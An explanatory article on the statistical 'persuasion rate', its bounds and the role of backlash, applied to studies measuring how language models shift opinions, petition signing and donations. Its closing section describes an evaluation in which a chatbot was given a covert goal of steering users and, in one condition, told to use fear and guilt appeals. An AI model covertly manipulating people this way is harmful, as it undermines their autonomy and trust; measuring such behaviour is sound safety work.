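# How many people does an AI system persuade? The persuasion rate and why evaluations cannot observe it directly

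## What is the persuasion rate?

The persuasion rate is the share of people who take a position or action after a persuasive message, among those who would not have taken it otherwise. Two economists introduced it in 2007 to measure a television channel's effect on an election, and others then used it to compare newspapers, canvassers, phone calls and advertisements. It can be calculated the same way for an AI system.

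Suppose a thousand people each talk to a chatbot that argues for a congestion charge in their city, and 500 of them support the charge afterwards. The chatbot persuaded all 500 only if none of them would have supported the charge otherwise. Among the other 500, there may be a few who would have supported it without the conversation but found the arguments so grating that they turned against it. We therefore can't tell from the final number of supporters how many people the chatbot persuaded, how many it put off, and how many would have supported the charge anyway.

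### Two answers for each person

Statisticians separate them with potential outcomes, a notation that goes back to work by Neyman in 1923 and Rubin in 1974. Each person has two potential outcomes. Y(1) is the answer the person would give with the message, and Y(0) is the answer the same person would give at the same moment without it. Each outcome is 1 if the answer is the position the persuader wants, here support for the charge, and 0 if it is anything else, such as opposition, indecision or indifference.

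Nobody can both have the conversation and not have it, so researchers can observe only one of each person's two answers. They therefore assign people at random, by coin flip, either to talk to the chatbot or to join a control group that doesn't. Because the assignment doesn't depend on anyone's opinions, the two groups are alike on average. The share of supporters in the control group, called the control rate (p0), therefore estimates the share of all participants who would support the charge without talking to the chatbot. The share of supporters among those who talked to it is the treated rate (p1).

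Suppose support is 40 percent in the control group and 50 percent in the treated group. The average treatment effect, p1 minus p0, is then 10 percentage points. This doesn't mean that the chatbot persuaded 100 of its thousand listeners, and the reason is easiest to see with the hidden answers filled in.

### The four types of person

Two yes-or-no answers allow four combinations, so there are four types of people. *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-in-Differences* (Jun and Lee, 2026) calls them treatment-persuadable, already-persuaded, never-persuadable and treatment-contrarian. The example below uses plainer names and invented numbers that fit the experiment just described.

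| Type | Without the message, Y(0) | With the message, Y(1) | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Won over | 0 | 1 | 150 |
| Already convinced | 1 | 1 | 350 |
| Unmoved | 0 | 0 | 450 |
| Pushed away | 1 | 0 | 50 |

After the conversation the supporters are the 150 won over and the 350 already convinced, which makes 500. Without it they would have been the 350 already convinced and the 50 pushed away, which makes 400. Everything of interest is a ratio of these counts:

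- The average treatment effect is the won over minus the pushed away, as a share of everyone: (150 − 50) / 1,000, or 10 percentage points.
- The persuasion rate, θ, is P(Y(1)=1 | Y(0)=0), the won over as a share of all who would not have supported the charge without the message: 150 / (150 + 450), or 25 percent.
- The backward persuasion rate is P(Y(0)=0 | Y(1)=1), the won over as a share of all who support the charge after the message: 150 / (150 + 350), or 30 percent.

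So the chatbot persuaded 150 people. The average effect reflects only the net change of 100, because each person pushed away cancels out one person won over.

The persuasion rate leaves people who are already convinced out of its denominator because they would support the charge whatever the chatbot said. Counting them as failures of persuasion would make any message look weak in an audience that mostly agrees with it. Researchers usually call addressing such people "preaching to the converted". The backward rate instead excludes everyone who does not hold the position after the message, the people with whom, in Jun and Lee's phrase, the persuader was "talking to a brick wall".

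θ also leaves out the 50 people the chatbot pushed away. It covers only people the message could win, and these 50 would have been supporters without it, so they are in neither the numerator nor the denominator. If the chatbot had pushed away 150 people instead of 50 (with 250 already convinced instead of 350), θ would still be 25 percent, but the average effect would be zero.

What θ adds to the average effect is a sense of how much there was to do. Imagine two towns of a thousand people, and assume that the chatbot pushes nobody away in either. In the first, support goes from 10 percent to 20 percent; in the second, from 80 percent to 90. The average effect is 10 points both times. But in the first town the chatbot had 900 people left to convince and won 100 of them, a persuasion rate of 11 percent, and in the second it had 200 left and won 100, a rate of 50 percent. Many persuadable people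 and a weak message can produce the same average as few persuadable people and a strong one. (Whether the arguments themselves were any better in the second town is another matter. The holdouts there may simply have been easier to move.)

Jun and Lee discuss a reform of the political curriculum in Chinese high schools. A small average shift in students' attitudes could mean that few students were open to persuasion, or that many were but the new textbooks persuaded only a small share of them. A ministry that wanted a larger shift would target the material better if few students were open to persuasion, and rewrite it if many were.

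### From Fox News to a causal definition

The persuasion rate originated in a study of cable television, *The Fox News Effect* (DellaVigna and Kaplan 2007). Between October 1996 and November 2000, cable companies in 20 percent of American towns added the new, conservative Fox News Channel to their packages. After accounting for known differences between towns, which ones got the channel early was largely a matter of chance. The study compared voting in 9,256 towns with and without the channel and found that its arrival raised the Republican share of the presidential vote by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points.

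That looks tiny. But most people in a town with Fox News on cable did not watch it, and some of those who did were going to vote Republican anyway. DellaVigna and Kaplan therefore scaled the effect up on both counts. In the general form that DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), in *Persuasion*, used for a survey of the field, the formula is

f = (yT − yC) / (eT − eC) × 1 / (1 − y0)

where yT and yC are the shares of the treatment and control groups that take the action, eT and eC are the shares of each group that actually receive the message, and y0 is the share that would take the action if there were no message. Researchers often cannot observe y0 and put yC in its place.

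Two of the survey's examples illustrate the formula. In a 1926 study, Gosnell gave 3,000 people a card reminding them to register to vote and gave 2,700 others nothing. Registration was 42 percent with the card and 33 percent without it. Dividing the nine-point difference by the 67 percent who did not register without the card gives f = 13.4 percent. In the other example, which is hypothetical, mailers raise turnout by one percentage point in a population where 80 percent already vote, and only 10 percent of the treatment group receives the mailer. The one-point effect can sound small, but f is 0.01 / (0.1 × 0.2), or 50 percent.

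For Fox News the formula needs an extra correction, because the data are shares of votes cast and the channel brought to the polls some viewers who would not otherwise have voted. With the turnout and vote shares of 2000, the persuasion rate is 1.024 times the shift in the vote divided by the shift in the audience. DellaVigna and Kaplan got 3.4 percent when they compared towns within the same congressional district and 8.3 percent when they compared towns within the same county. Both figures count as audience anyone who recalled watching the channel in the past week. If the audience is instead the people whose viewing diaries show at least one full half-hour of it that week, the same shifts in the vote give estimates of 11.6 and 28.3 percent. The range in their headline finding, that Fox News convinced 3 to 28 percent of its viewers to vote Republican, therefore comes mostly from the definition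 of a viewer.

Economists quickly adopted the measure and generally read f as the probability that the message convinces a person who is not yet convinced. In *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* (2022), Jun and Lee wrote that probability as P(Y(1)=1 | Y(0)=0), reserved the name "persuasion rate" for it, and showed that f is not, in general, the persuasion rate of any group. The abstract of the journal version (2023) adds that f often overstates the persuasion rate.

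The formula's two divisions refer to different groups. Dividing by eT − eC gives the effect among compliers, the people who watch the channel if, and only if, their cable package has it, but dividing by 1 − y0 uses the share of unconvinced people in the whole population. As a result, f can be higher than the persuasion rate for either group, as it is in this made-up town. Of the town's 1,000 residents, 600 would not vote Republican without Fox News. When the channel arrives, 200 people start watching, including 180 of those 600, and it persuades 60 of the 180. Republican support rises by 6 points, so f is 0.06 / 0.2 / 0.6, or 50 percent. Yet the rate among compliers is 60 out of 180, or a third. If the channel would have persuaded another 60 of the residents who never tuned in, had they watched, the rate for the whole town is 120 out of 600, or 20 percent.

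The formula can give even worse results with real data. In an earlier version of *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, Jun and Lee (2019) applied it to a field experiment that gave households free subscriptions to the *Washington Post*. They used regular newspaper reading as the exposure and a vote for the Democratic candidate as the outcome, and got 1.10, or 110 percent, which is impossible for a probability.

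They also reanalyzed the Fox News data, assuming that the channel pushed nobody away from the Republicans. The persuasion rate for the whole population could be anywhere from about 1 to 99 percent. For compliers, the people who watched the channel because their cable package included it, the rate was at least 12 percent when the comparison was within districts and at least 37 percent when it was within counties. These lower bounds are close to or above DellaVigna and Kaplan's diary figures. The original estimates therefore describe compliers reasonably well, but the data barely narrow the range for everyone else.

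Much of this difficulty disappears in an experiment where everyone in the treatment group receives the message and nobody in the control group does. Then eT − eC is 1, everyone is a complier, and f simplifies to (p1 − p0) / (1 − p0), the average effect divided by the share left to convince. Jun and Lee prove that this ratio equals θ if and only if the message pushes nobody away. In the congestion-charge example, the ratio is 10 / 60, or 17 percent, but the true rate is 25 percent, because the numerator subtracts the 50 people pushed away from the number won over.

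### Necessary and sufficient causes

The computer scientist Judea Pearl had reached much the same quantities some years earlier, while studying questions from law and epidemiology such as whether an exposure caused an illness. *Probabilities of causation* (Pearl, 1999) defines the probability of necessity as the chance that an outcome would not have occurred without the cause, given that both occurred. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that the cause would have produced the outcome, given that neither occurred. Pearl noted that epidemiologists already used the ratio (p1 − p0) / (1 − p0), which they called the "relative difference", to measure how susceptible a population is to a risk factor. This ratio equals f when the risk factor is a message.

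The backward persuasion rate is the probability of necessity. Of the 500 people who support the charge after talking to the chatbot, the conversation was necessary for 30 percent, and the rest would have supported it anyway. Courts care about this quantity because it bears on responsibility after the fact. Tian and Pearl (2013) point out in *Probabilities of Causation* that courts have often held an exposure responsible for an illness when it more than doubles the risk. This rule is sound, if conservative, when the exposed and unexposed don't differ in other ways, because the probability of necessity must then exceed one half. By the same reasoning, if a randomly assigned message more than doubles support for a policy, most of the people who support the policy after the message do so because of it.

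Under random assignment, θ equals Pearl's probability of sufficiency, which is the probability that the message would persuade someone who did not receive it and does not hold the position. Random assignment makes these people a random sample of everyone with Y(0)=0, so the message would persuade the same share of both groups.

The equality can fail when people choose for themselves whether to use the chatbot. Of the 600 participants who would not support the charge without the chatbot, it can win over 150. Suppose 200 of the 600 open the chat unprompted, including 100 of the persuadable ones. The 400 who stay away then include the other 50. The persuasion rate is still 25 percent for all 600, but it is 50 percent among the people who opened the chat. Pearl's probability of sufficiency, which concerns the people who stayed away, is 12.5 percent. All three figures are correct, but they describe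 different groups. Usage logs cover only the people who opened the chat, so someone with no other data would be looking at the highest figure.

### Compared with what, and persuaded to what?

A researcher has to specify two things before θ is defined. One is what "without the message" means. In the Fox News study, every town in the audience sample had CNN, whether or not it had Fox News. For the Chinese students, the alternative was the old political textbook, which had its own agenda. With a chatbot, the control might be no conversation, a chat on a neutral topic, or a campaign advertisement for the same policy, and each choice changes Y(0) and therefore the persuasion rate. Suppose an advertisement for the congestion charge would by itself have won over 90 of the 150 people whom the chatbot won over, and changed nobody else's answer. Measured against the advertisement, those 90 count as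 already convinced, so the chatbot's persuasion rate falls from 25 percent to 60 out of 510, about 12 percent, even though the chatbot and its listeners are the same.

The persuasion rate also depends on how the outcome is defined. Many opinions are measured on a scale, so someone has to choose the score at which a person counts as supporting the policy. If the cut-off is 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, a person who moves from 48 to 52 after seeing the message counts as persuaded, and a person who moves from 10 to 45 does not. If the cut-off is 40, the first person already supported the policy before seeing the message, and the second counts as persuaded. No single definition is the correct one, and the same message's persuasion rates for "at least leans towards the policy" and "would sign a petition" can differ several-fold.

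Even when the outcome is a vote, the persuasion rate depends on which people are counted. DellaVigna and Kaplan used a single rate, f, for Democratic voters and for people who would have stayed at home. Their later chapter, *The Political Impact of Media Bias*, used "persuasion rate" only for Democratic voters who switched and "mobilization rate" for non-voters who turned out. In the newspaper experiment, Jun and Lee estimated a persuasion rate for regular newspaper reading of at least 7 percent when the denominator included everyone who would not have voted Democratic, and at least 10 percent when it included only people who would have voted for somebody else.

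## Why can no experiment observe the persuasion rate directly?

Once a researcher fixes the comparison and the outcome, θ is a definite number. An experiment still can't observe it, because each participant gives only one of the two answers that θ depends on. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference.

Holland described two ways around the problem. One is to assume that things stay the same unless something disturbs them. If I flick a switch and the light comes on, I am confident that it would otherwise have stayed off, because it was off a moment ago and lights rarely come on by themselves. If the light had been flickering all evening, I would be much less confident. Anyone who compares people's answers before and after a message has to make a similar assumption about what the answers would have been without the message,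 even though opinions do change on their own.

The other way is to estimate the average effect instead of each person's effect. This works because the average of Y(1) − Y(0) over a population equals the average of Y(1) minus the average of Y(0), and estimating each of those averages takes only one answer per person.

The persuasion rate doesn't split up like this. A person counts as persuaded only if Y(0) is 0 and Y(1) is 1, so θ depends on how often the two answers occur together in the same person (their joint distribution). The experiment shows how often each answer occurs separately, p0 and p1, but not which supporters in the treated group would also have been supporters in the control group.

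Economists met the same obstacle when they evaluated social programmes. In *Making the Most Out Of Social Experiments*, Clements, Heckman and Smith (1994) showed that even an ideal experiment generally determines only a programme's mean impact, not the median impact or how impacts vary from person to person. The exception is a programme that affects everyone equally, because each person's impact then equals the mean. This exception doesn't apply when a message has an average effect of, say, 10 percentage points on a yes-or-no outcome. Each person's effect can only be 1, 0 or −1, so the message must have affected some people differently from others.

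### One result, many possible audiences

Suppose the congestion-charge experiment's rates of 40 and 50 percent are exact, so that 400 of the 1,000 people would support the charge without the chatbot and 500 would support it with the chatbot. The four types of person then fit into a grid whose totals we know and whose cells we don't:

| | Would not support it without the chatbot (600) | Would support it without the chatbot (400) |
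|---|---|---|
| Supports it with the chatbot (500) | Won over | Already convinced |
| Does not support it with the chatbot (500) | Unmoved | Pushed away |

Because the totals are fixed, any one cell determines the other three. Zhang and Richardson (2025), in *Individual Treatment Effect*, use the already convinced as the free number and call it t. If t people are already convinced, the chatbot won over 500 − t, pushed away 400 − t and left 100 + t unmoved. Nothing in the experiment fixes t, which can be anything from 0 to 400. Here are four of the possibilities, including the one from the earlier example with 50 people pushed away:

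| Won over | Already convinced | Unmoved | Pushed away | Persuasion rate θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 400 | 500 | 0 | 17% |
| 150 | 350 | 450 | 50 | 25% |
| 300 | 200 | 300 | 200 | 50% |
| 500 | 0 | 100 | 400 | 83% |

Every row has 400 supporters without the chatbot and 500 with it, so an experiment on any of these audiences would give the same result. But the chatbot changes only 100 people's answers if it pushes nobody away, and 900 at the other extreme, where it wins over 500 people and pushes away 400, so that the changes nearly cancel out.

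The row with 300 people won over is what we would see if the answer someone gives after the conversation were unrelated to the answer they would have given without it. Half of the people who would have been in favor without the conversation end up in favor, and so do half of everyone else. This would be strange for people with settled views, but less so for people who had barely thought about the charge and would have answered more or less at random.

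Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, gives a starker case from website testing. Half of the users shown the old version of a page click, and so do half of those shown the new one. The change may have affected nobody, or it may have turned every non-clicker into a clicker and every clicker into a non-clicker. Kallus proves that the share of people a change harms cannot be determined "even given infinite data", except in degenerate cases where similar people all respond alike under one of the two versions. In the persuasion setting, one such case is when nobody would hold the position without the message. The message then has nobody to push away, so θ equals p1.

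### From the two rates to a range

The two rates do rule out some values of θ. The message wins over a share w of all people and pushes away a share b, the backlash share.

Everyone the message wins over holds the position afterwards and would not have held it without the message, so the upper bound on w is the smaller of p1 and 1 − p0.

For the floor, recall that the average effect is the share won over minus the share pushed away:

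p1 − p0 = w − b

Since b can't be negative, w must be at least p1 − p0. It can't be negative either, so

max(0, p1 − p0) ≤ w ≤ min(p1, 1 − p0)

Dividing all three parts by 1 − p0 turns w into the persuasion rate:

max(0, (p1 − p0) / (1 − p0)) ≤ θ ≤ min(1, p1 / (1 − p0))

These are the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds, which describe how far separate distributions constrain a joint one. In the example, the lower bound is 0.10 / 0.60, or 17 percent, and the upper bound is 0.50 / 0.60, or 83 percent. The backward persuasion rate divides the same numerator by p1 instead, so for the same audience it lies between 20 and 100 percent.

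The two rates cannot narrow this range any further, because every value in it is possible for some audience with those rates. Of the 1,000 people, 400 would support the charge without the chatbot and 500 support it with the chatbot. If the 500 include all of the 400, the chatbot has won over 100 people and pushed nobody away. If they include only 399 of the 400, it has won over 101 people and pushed one away. Each further person pushed away requires one more person won over to keep the total at 500, until the chatbot has won over 500 people and pushed away all 400. The control rate and treated rate are the same in every case.

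Kawakami and Tian (2026), in *Identification and Bounding of Joint Expectation over Potential Outcomes*, describe when the two ends of such a range apply. One end applies if people keep their order, so that if Ann would be more favorable than Ben without the treatment, she is not less favorable than Ben with it. For yes-or-no answers, this means the treatment moves people in only one direction. They consider this plausible when the two conditions differ mainly in dose or delivery, such as the same course taught online and in person. The other end applies if the order reverses, which might happen when a remedial class mostly helps the students who would otherwise do worst. A chatbot that promoted the congestion charge purely as a free-market reform might also reverse the order, by attracting drivers who dislike regulation and annoying environmentalists who would otherwise have backed the charge.

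It would be surprising if a chatbot annoyed all 400 of them, though. *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (2024) notes that outcomes reach the ends of the bounds only under extreme conditions, but that randomization cannot tighten the bounds because it provides no information about the joint distribution. When Clements and colleagues studied a social programme's effects on women's earnings and employment, they had to assume that outcomes with and without the programme were strongly and positively related before they got plausible distributions of its impact. The published version, *Making The Most Out Of Programme Evaluations and Social Experiments* (Heckman, Smith and Clements, 1997), called the classical probability inequalities "not very informative" about those distributions. The chatbot's persuasion rate is probably closer to 17 percent than to 83, but the reasons for thinking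 so have to come from what is known about people and arguments, since the experiment is equally compatible with both.

### What assuming away backlash does

The equation p1 − p0 = w − b also shows exactly what is missing. Solving it for w and dividing by 1 − p0 gives

θ = (p1 − p0 + b) / (1 − p0)

The experiment measures every term on the right except b, the backlash share. This share can't exceed p0, because only people who would otherwise hold the position can be pushed away from it, and it can't exceed 1 − p1, because everyone pushed away ends up without the position. When support falls, b must also be at least p0 − p1. In the example, b can be anything from 0 to 40 percent, and each percentage point of b adds 1.67 percentage points to θ.

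With p0 and p1 held at the values the experiment found, more backlash means a higher persuasion rate. If the chatbot drove away 200 supporters and support still rose by 100, it must have won over 300 other people. Backlash not offset by new supporters would have lowered p1.

This also means that a message with a larger average effect may have won over fewer people. A second chatbot might raise support for the charge from 40 to only 45 percent because it wins over 15 percent of its audience but pushes away 10 percent. Its persuasion rate would be 25 percent. If the original chatbot pushed nobody away, its rate was 17 percent. The experiment would correctly rank the original chatbot higher on net change, which is what matters to a campaign counting votes, but it could not reliably show which chatbot changed more minds in the intended direction.

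The no-backlash assumption sets b to zero and leaves

θ = (p1 − p0) / (1 − p0)

This is the rescaled average effect again, as Lemma 1 in Jun and Lee's *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* shows. The range from 17 to 83 percent narrows to its lower end, 17 percent. The counts in the grid are also determined, with 400 people already convinced, 500 unmoved and 100 won over.

Under this assumption, we can even classify some individual participants. A participant who talked to the chatbot and doesn't support the charge must be unmoved, because the assumption rules out the only other possibility, that the chatbot pushed them away. A supporter in the control group must be already convinced. But among the 500 supporters who talked to the chatbot, we still can't tell the 100 whom the chatbot won over from the 400 who would have supported the charge anyway.

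All of this precision comes from assuming that b is zero. An experiment can find p1 above p0 with or without backlash, so that result can't confirm the assumption. We need other evidence to tell whether real messages push people away.

The rescaled number is still useful to a reader who rejects the assumption. Since b can only add to the numerator, (p1 − p0) / (1 − p0) is a lower bound on θ whatever the backlash share is. Tian and Pearl proved the equivalent result for probabilities of causation in 2000, showing that the estimates that are exact when nobody responds in the opposite direction are lower bounds when some people do. For Gosnell's voter-registration cards, θ is therefore at least 13.4 percent. The upper bound is 42 / 67, or 63 percent, which would require the card to have put off everyone who would have registered without it.

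Jun and Lee (2025), in *Persuasion Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs*, report a result in this form. They asked whether *Jacobson v. Massachusetts*, the 1905 US Supreme Court ruling that upheld compulsory smallpox vaccination, provoked anti-vaccine writing in newspapers. They compared hand-labeled articles published just before and just after the decision. Bias-corrected estimates put the share of articles with anti-vaccine content at 17.8 percent before the ruling and 29.6 percent after it. The outcome here is anti-vaccine content, so the "no backlash" assumption would mean that the ruling never made an article more favorable to vaccines. Jun and Lee thought that it plausibly had in some cases, so they dropped the assumption and described the persuasion rate as at least 14.3 percent. The same two shares imply an upper bound of 36 percent.

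### When support falls or stays level

If the average effect is negative, the rescaling formula gives a negative number, which cannot be a share of people. Suppose support for the charge is 50 percent in the control group and 40 percent among people who talked to the chatbot. The formula gives −0.10 / 0.50, or −20 percent. Jun and Lee point out that the sharp lower bound in this case is zero.

The upper bound can still be high, and here it is 0.40 / 0.50, or 80 percent. The possibilities range from the chatbot pushing away 100 people and winning over none to it pushing away all 500 would-be supporters and winning over 400 of the 500 people who would not have supported the charge. A negative average effect means that the message pushed away more people than it won over, but the message may still have persuaded some people.

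What it does settle is whether the no-backlash assumption holds. A message can't reduce support without pushing somebody away, so in this example b is at least 10 percent and the assumption is false. (In a real experiment the fall would first have to be too large to put down to chance.)

An average effect of zero is even less informative. When support is 50 percent in both groups, as in Kallus's website example, θ can be anything from 0 to 100 percent. If a safety evaluation finds that an AI system has no average effect on opinion, the system may have influenced no one, or it may have influenced many people in opposite directions. Kallus writes that a product change with zero average effect "cannot in earnest be called 'harmless.'"

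### How wide is the range?

The width depends heavily on how many people hold the position without the message. When p1 is at least p0 and the two rates add up to no more than 1, the upper bound is p1 / (1 − p0) and the lower bound is (p1 − p0) / (1 − p0). Subtracting one from the other gives

width = p0 / (1 − p0)

The width of the range depends on the control rate but not the treated rate. The range exists because we don't know how many would-be supporters the message pushed away, which could be anywhere from none to all of them. With a control rate of 0.40, the width is 0.40 / 0.60, or 67 percentage points, while with a control rate of 0.02 it is 0.02 / 0.98, or about 2 points.

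If the two rates add up to more than 1, the two sets of supporters must overlap, so some people must be already convinced. The upper bound is then 100 percent, and the width of the range is (1 − p1) / (1 − p0). The range narrows as p1 approaches 1, because few people could then have been pushed away.

| Control rate p0 | Treated rate p1 | Lowest θ | Highest θ | Width in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
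| 2% | 7% | 5.1% | 7.1% | 2.0 |
| 10% | 20% | 11.1% | 22.2% | 11.1 |
| 40% | 50% | 16.7% | 83.3% | 66.7 |
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% | 100 |
| 80% | 90% | 50% | 100% | 50 |

The rows for 10 to 20 percent and 80 to 90 percent show the two towns from the earlier comparison, which assumed that the chatbot pushed nobody away. Without that assumption, the rate is between 11 and 22 percent in the first town and at least 50 percent in the second. These ranges don't overlap, so the chatbot persuaded a larger share of the available people in the second town, however much backlash there was in either.

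Outcomes such as signing a new petition or donating to an obscure charity belong near the top of the table. Few people would do either unprompted, so the AI system can dissuade only a few, and the average effect, the rescaled ratio and θ are all close. Opinions on familiar political questions usually belong further down, because a large part of the audience already agrees.

A range that is narrow in percentage points can still be wide in proportion. If 2 percent of people sign the petition without the message and 3 percent sign with it, θ lies between 1.0 and 3.1 percent. In an audience of a million, the message persuaded between 10,000 and 30,000 people. Whenever the width formula above applies, the upper bound is p1 / (p1 − p0) times the lower one. Small effects therefore leave the number of people persuaded especially uncertain, even when the control rate is low.

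### Why more participants don't help

Sampling error is a separate problem, which a larger experiment reduces. Suppose the congestion-charge study has 1,000 participants, half in each group, and finds support of 40 and 50 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for the average effect is roughly 4 to 16 percentage points. With a million participants and the same percentages, it narrows to 9.8 to 10.2 points.

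With a million participants, the persuasion rate is still somewhere between 17 and 83 percent. The extra participants make the estimates of the two bounds more precise but don't bring the bounds closer together, because each person still gave only one answer. The added precision does help someone who wants to report only the lower bound. A one-sided 95 percent confidence interval for it starts at about 9 percent with 1,000 participants and at about 16.4 percent with a million.

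The newspaper study has both kinds of uncertainty. The standard error of the 14.3 percent estimate is 6.8 percentage points, so the one-sided interval that Jun and Lee recommend when backlash is possible starts at only about 3 percent. More labeled articles would raise confidence in the lower bound but would not close the gap between 14 and 36 percent.

Zhang and Richardson apply this to predictions about individuals. They assume an experiment so large that it has no sampling error, and look for a set of effects guaranteed to cover at least 95 percent of people. If the share with the outcome is between 5 and 95 percent in both groups, the only set of neighboring values with that guarantee is the full set of −1, 0 and 1. The congestion-charge experiment easily meets that condition. Even with unlimited participants, its two rates alone could not rule out that more than one person in twenty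 was won over, or that more than one in twenty was pushed away.

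## What do evaluations of AI persuasion report, and can a persuasion rate be recovered from it?

Calculating the range for θ requires the control rate p0 and the treated rate p1. Evaluations of language models usually collect enough data for both, because most include a control group that answers the same questions. But their headline result is often a different measure, such as a change in average opinion or an odds ratio, and only some of these results can be converted into a range for θ.

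### Shifts on an attitude scale

Many studies report the difference between two average scores. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 UK adults talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The model argued for a stance the researchers had chosen, and participants rated their agreement with that stance from 0 to 100. The effect is the average final score of people who had a persuasive conversation, minus the average final score of a control group that didn't. It was 11.76 points for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 10.51 for GPT-4.5 and 9.05 for Grok-3.

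The 11.76 points are an average distance moved on a rating scale, not the percentage of people persuaded. Researchers abbreviate these points to "pp", for percentage points, which makes the two easy to confuse. The same average can come from very different changes in individual scores. Suppose 1,000 people rate the congestion charge from 0 to 100, and anyone above 50 counts as a supporter. Each row below compares the scores people would give without the chatbot with the scores they give after talking to it, and each has an average shift of 10 points.

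| Scores without and with the chatbot | Won over | Persuasion rate θ |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone goes from 30 to 40 | 0 of 1,000 | 0% |
| 100 people go from 0 to 100, and 900 stay at 0 | 100 of 1,000 | 10% |
| 250 people go from 20 to 80, 100 go from 75 to 25, and 650 stay at 20 | 250 of 900 | 28% |
| Everyone goes from 45 to 55 | 1,000 of 1,000 | 100% |

So a 10-point shift is compatible with any persuasion rate. But if we counted supporters at every possible cut-off from 0 to 100, the changes in support would average exactly 10 percentage points. The change at the one cut-off we care about can be far larger or smaller, or even negative.

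The average also gives a minimum for how many people moved. Nobody can move more than 100 points, so an average shift of 11.76 points means that at least 11.76 percent of people gave a higher score than they otherwise would have. GPT-4o therefore moved at least one in nine people. This doesn't show that one in nine changed sides, because some or all of them may have moved from 30 to 40, or from 80 to 95.

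The same caution applies to comparisons between persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with human persuaders, from random online workers to world debating champions, in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The elite debaters raised average agreement 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and the AI systems raised it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The AI systems may have won over more people than the debaters did, or they may have moved much the same people further.

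Anyone with the individual scores can choose a cut-off between the two sides, calculate the share of people above it in the treated and control groups, and put the two shares into the bounds. Hackenburg and colleagues have posted the data needed to reproduce their results, so this calculation is possible for their study.

They also publish one figure that looks much more like a persuasion rate. Among people who opposed the stance at the start, 48 percent of those who talked to an AI system ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 percent for the various classes of human persuader. These are shares of people, and the denominator leaves out those who already agreed. What the article's main text doesn't give is the share of initial opponents who ended up in support after the neutral chat. If it were 10 percent, θ among initial opponents would lie between 42 and 53 percent, and if it were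 20 percent, between 35 and 60. (Starting out opposed isn't quite the same as having a Y(0) of 0, because some people change their answer without being persuaded of anything.)

We can get an actual range by using a human conversation as the "without" condition, since the researchers randomly assigned people to an AI system or a human. The most successful class of humans persuaded 34 percent of initial opponents, and the AI systems persuaded 48 percent. Of the 66 percent whom those humans would have failed to persuade, the AI systems would have persuaded at least 14/66, or 21 percent, and at most 48/66, or 73 percent. These bounds are rough because the 48 percent pools several experiments, but they are bounds on a persuasion rate, namely how often AI succeeds where a skilled human wouldn't.

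In the last of the four experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 and canvassers from a professional fundraising firm each tried to get people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI system raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence, which is why the abstract describes AI as more than three times as effective. But a donation is also a score from 0 to 100, and the share of people who gave anything was only 6.0 percentage points higher with the AI system than with the canvassers. Even if each of those extra donors gave the full pound, they would account for only 6 pence of the 14.7-pence gap. The rest has to come from larger gifts by people who would have given to a canvasser anyway. If the outcome is "gives anything" and the comparison is a canvasser, θ is at least 6 percent.

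### Differences in a yes-or-no action

A study of petitions comes closer to providing the data needed to calculate the bounds. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 UK adults. Chatbots urged some participants to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear war and the treatment of mother pigs, while a control group talked to an AI system about something neutral. Signing meant entering a name and email address on a separate website, and the researchers counted only people who completed every step. The persuasive conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment (8,000 responses) and by 19.7 points in the second (9,950 responses).

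These figures are p1 − p0 for a yes-or-no outcome, so calculating the persuasion rate requires only p0, the control group's signing rate. The article reports that rate for each experiment only in its supplementary tables. Even without it, the persuasion rate is at least as large as the difference, because dividing the difference by 1 − p0 can't make it smaller. The persuasion rate was therefore at least 12.8 percent in the first experiment and at least 19.7 percent in the second, apart from sampling error.

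The upper bound is another matter. Here is how the range for the second experiment would depend on the control rate, using three invented values:

| Control signing rate, if it were | Lowest θ | Highest θ |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20.7% | 26.0% |
| 20% | 24.6% | 49.6% |
| 40% | 32.8% | 99.5% |

One more number in the article would tell readers how wide the range really is.

In an exploratory analysis, Hackenburg and colleagues split participants by how strongly they had agreed with the petition beforehand. The effect on signing came mostly from prior supporters, while the effect on attitudes came mostly from everyone else. So the people counted in θ were largely people who already agreed with the petition but wouldn't otherwise have signed it. Most readers of a headline that AI "persuaded at least a fifth of non-signers" would instead think that it had changed those people's minds about nuclear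 weapons or pigs. DellaVigna and Kaplan use a separate term, the mobilization rate, for non-voters who turn out, and it fits these results better.

The same experiments give a reason not to use attitude shifts as a proxy for action. Across the 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment, the correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing was 0.05. Across the eight persuasion strategies in the second, it was 0.18. Neither correlation was statistically significant, though with so few data points, a moderate relationship could have gone undetected. Still, the prompt that told models to argue from facts about the issue was among the best at shifting attitudes and the worst at getting signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, while a prompt that let the model combine all the strategies raised it by 23.7.

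### Odds ratios

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, reports nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a health supplement with Gemini 3 Pro, which was given a covert goal of steering them toward one option. In the "explicit steering" condition, its instructions told it to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear and guilt. In the "non-explicit" condition, its instructions included the goal but not the tactics, and told it not to deceive anyone. The control group read information cards instead.

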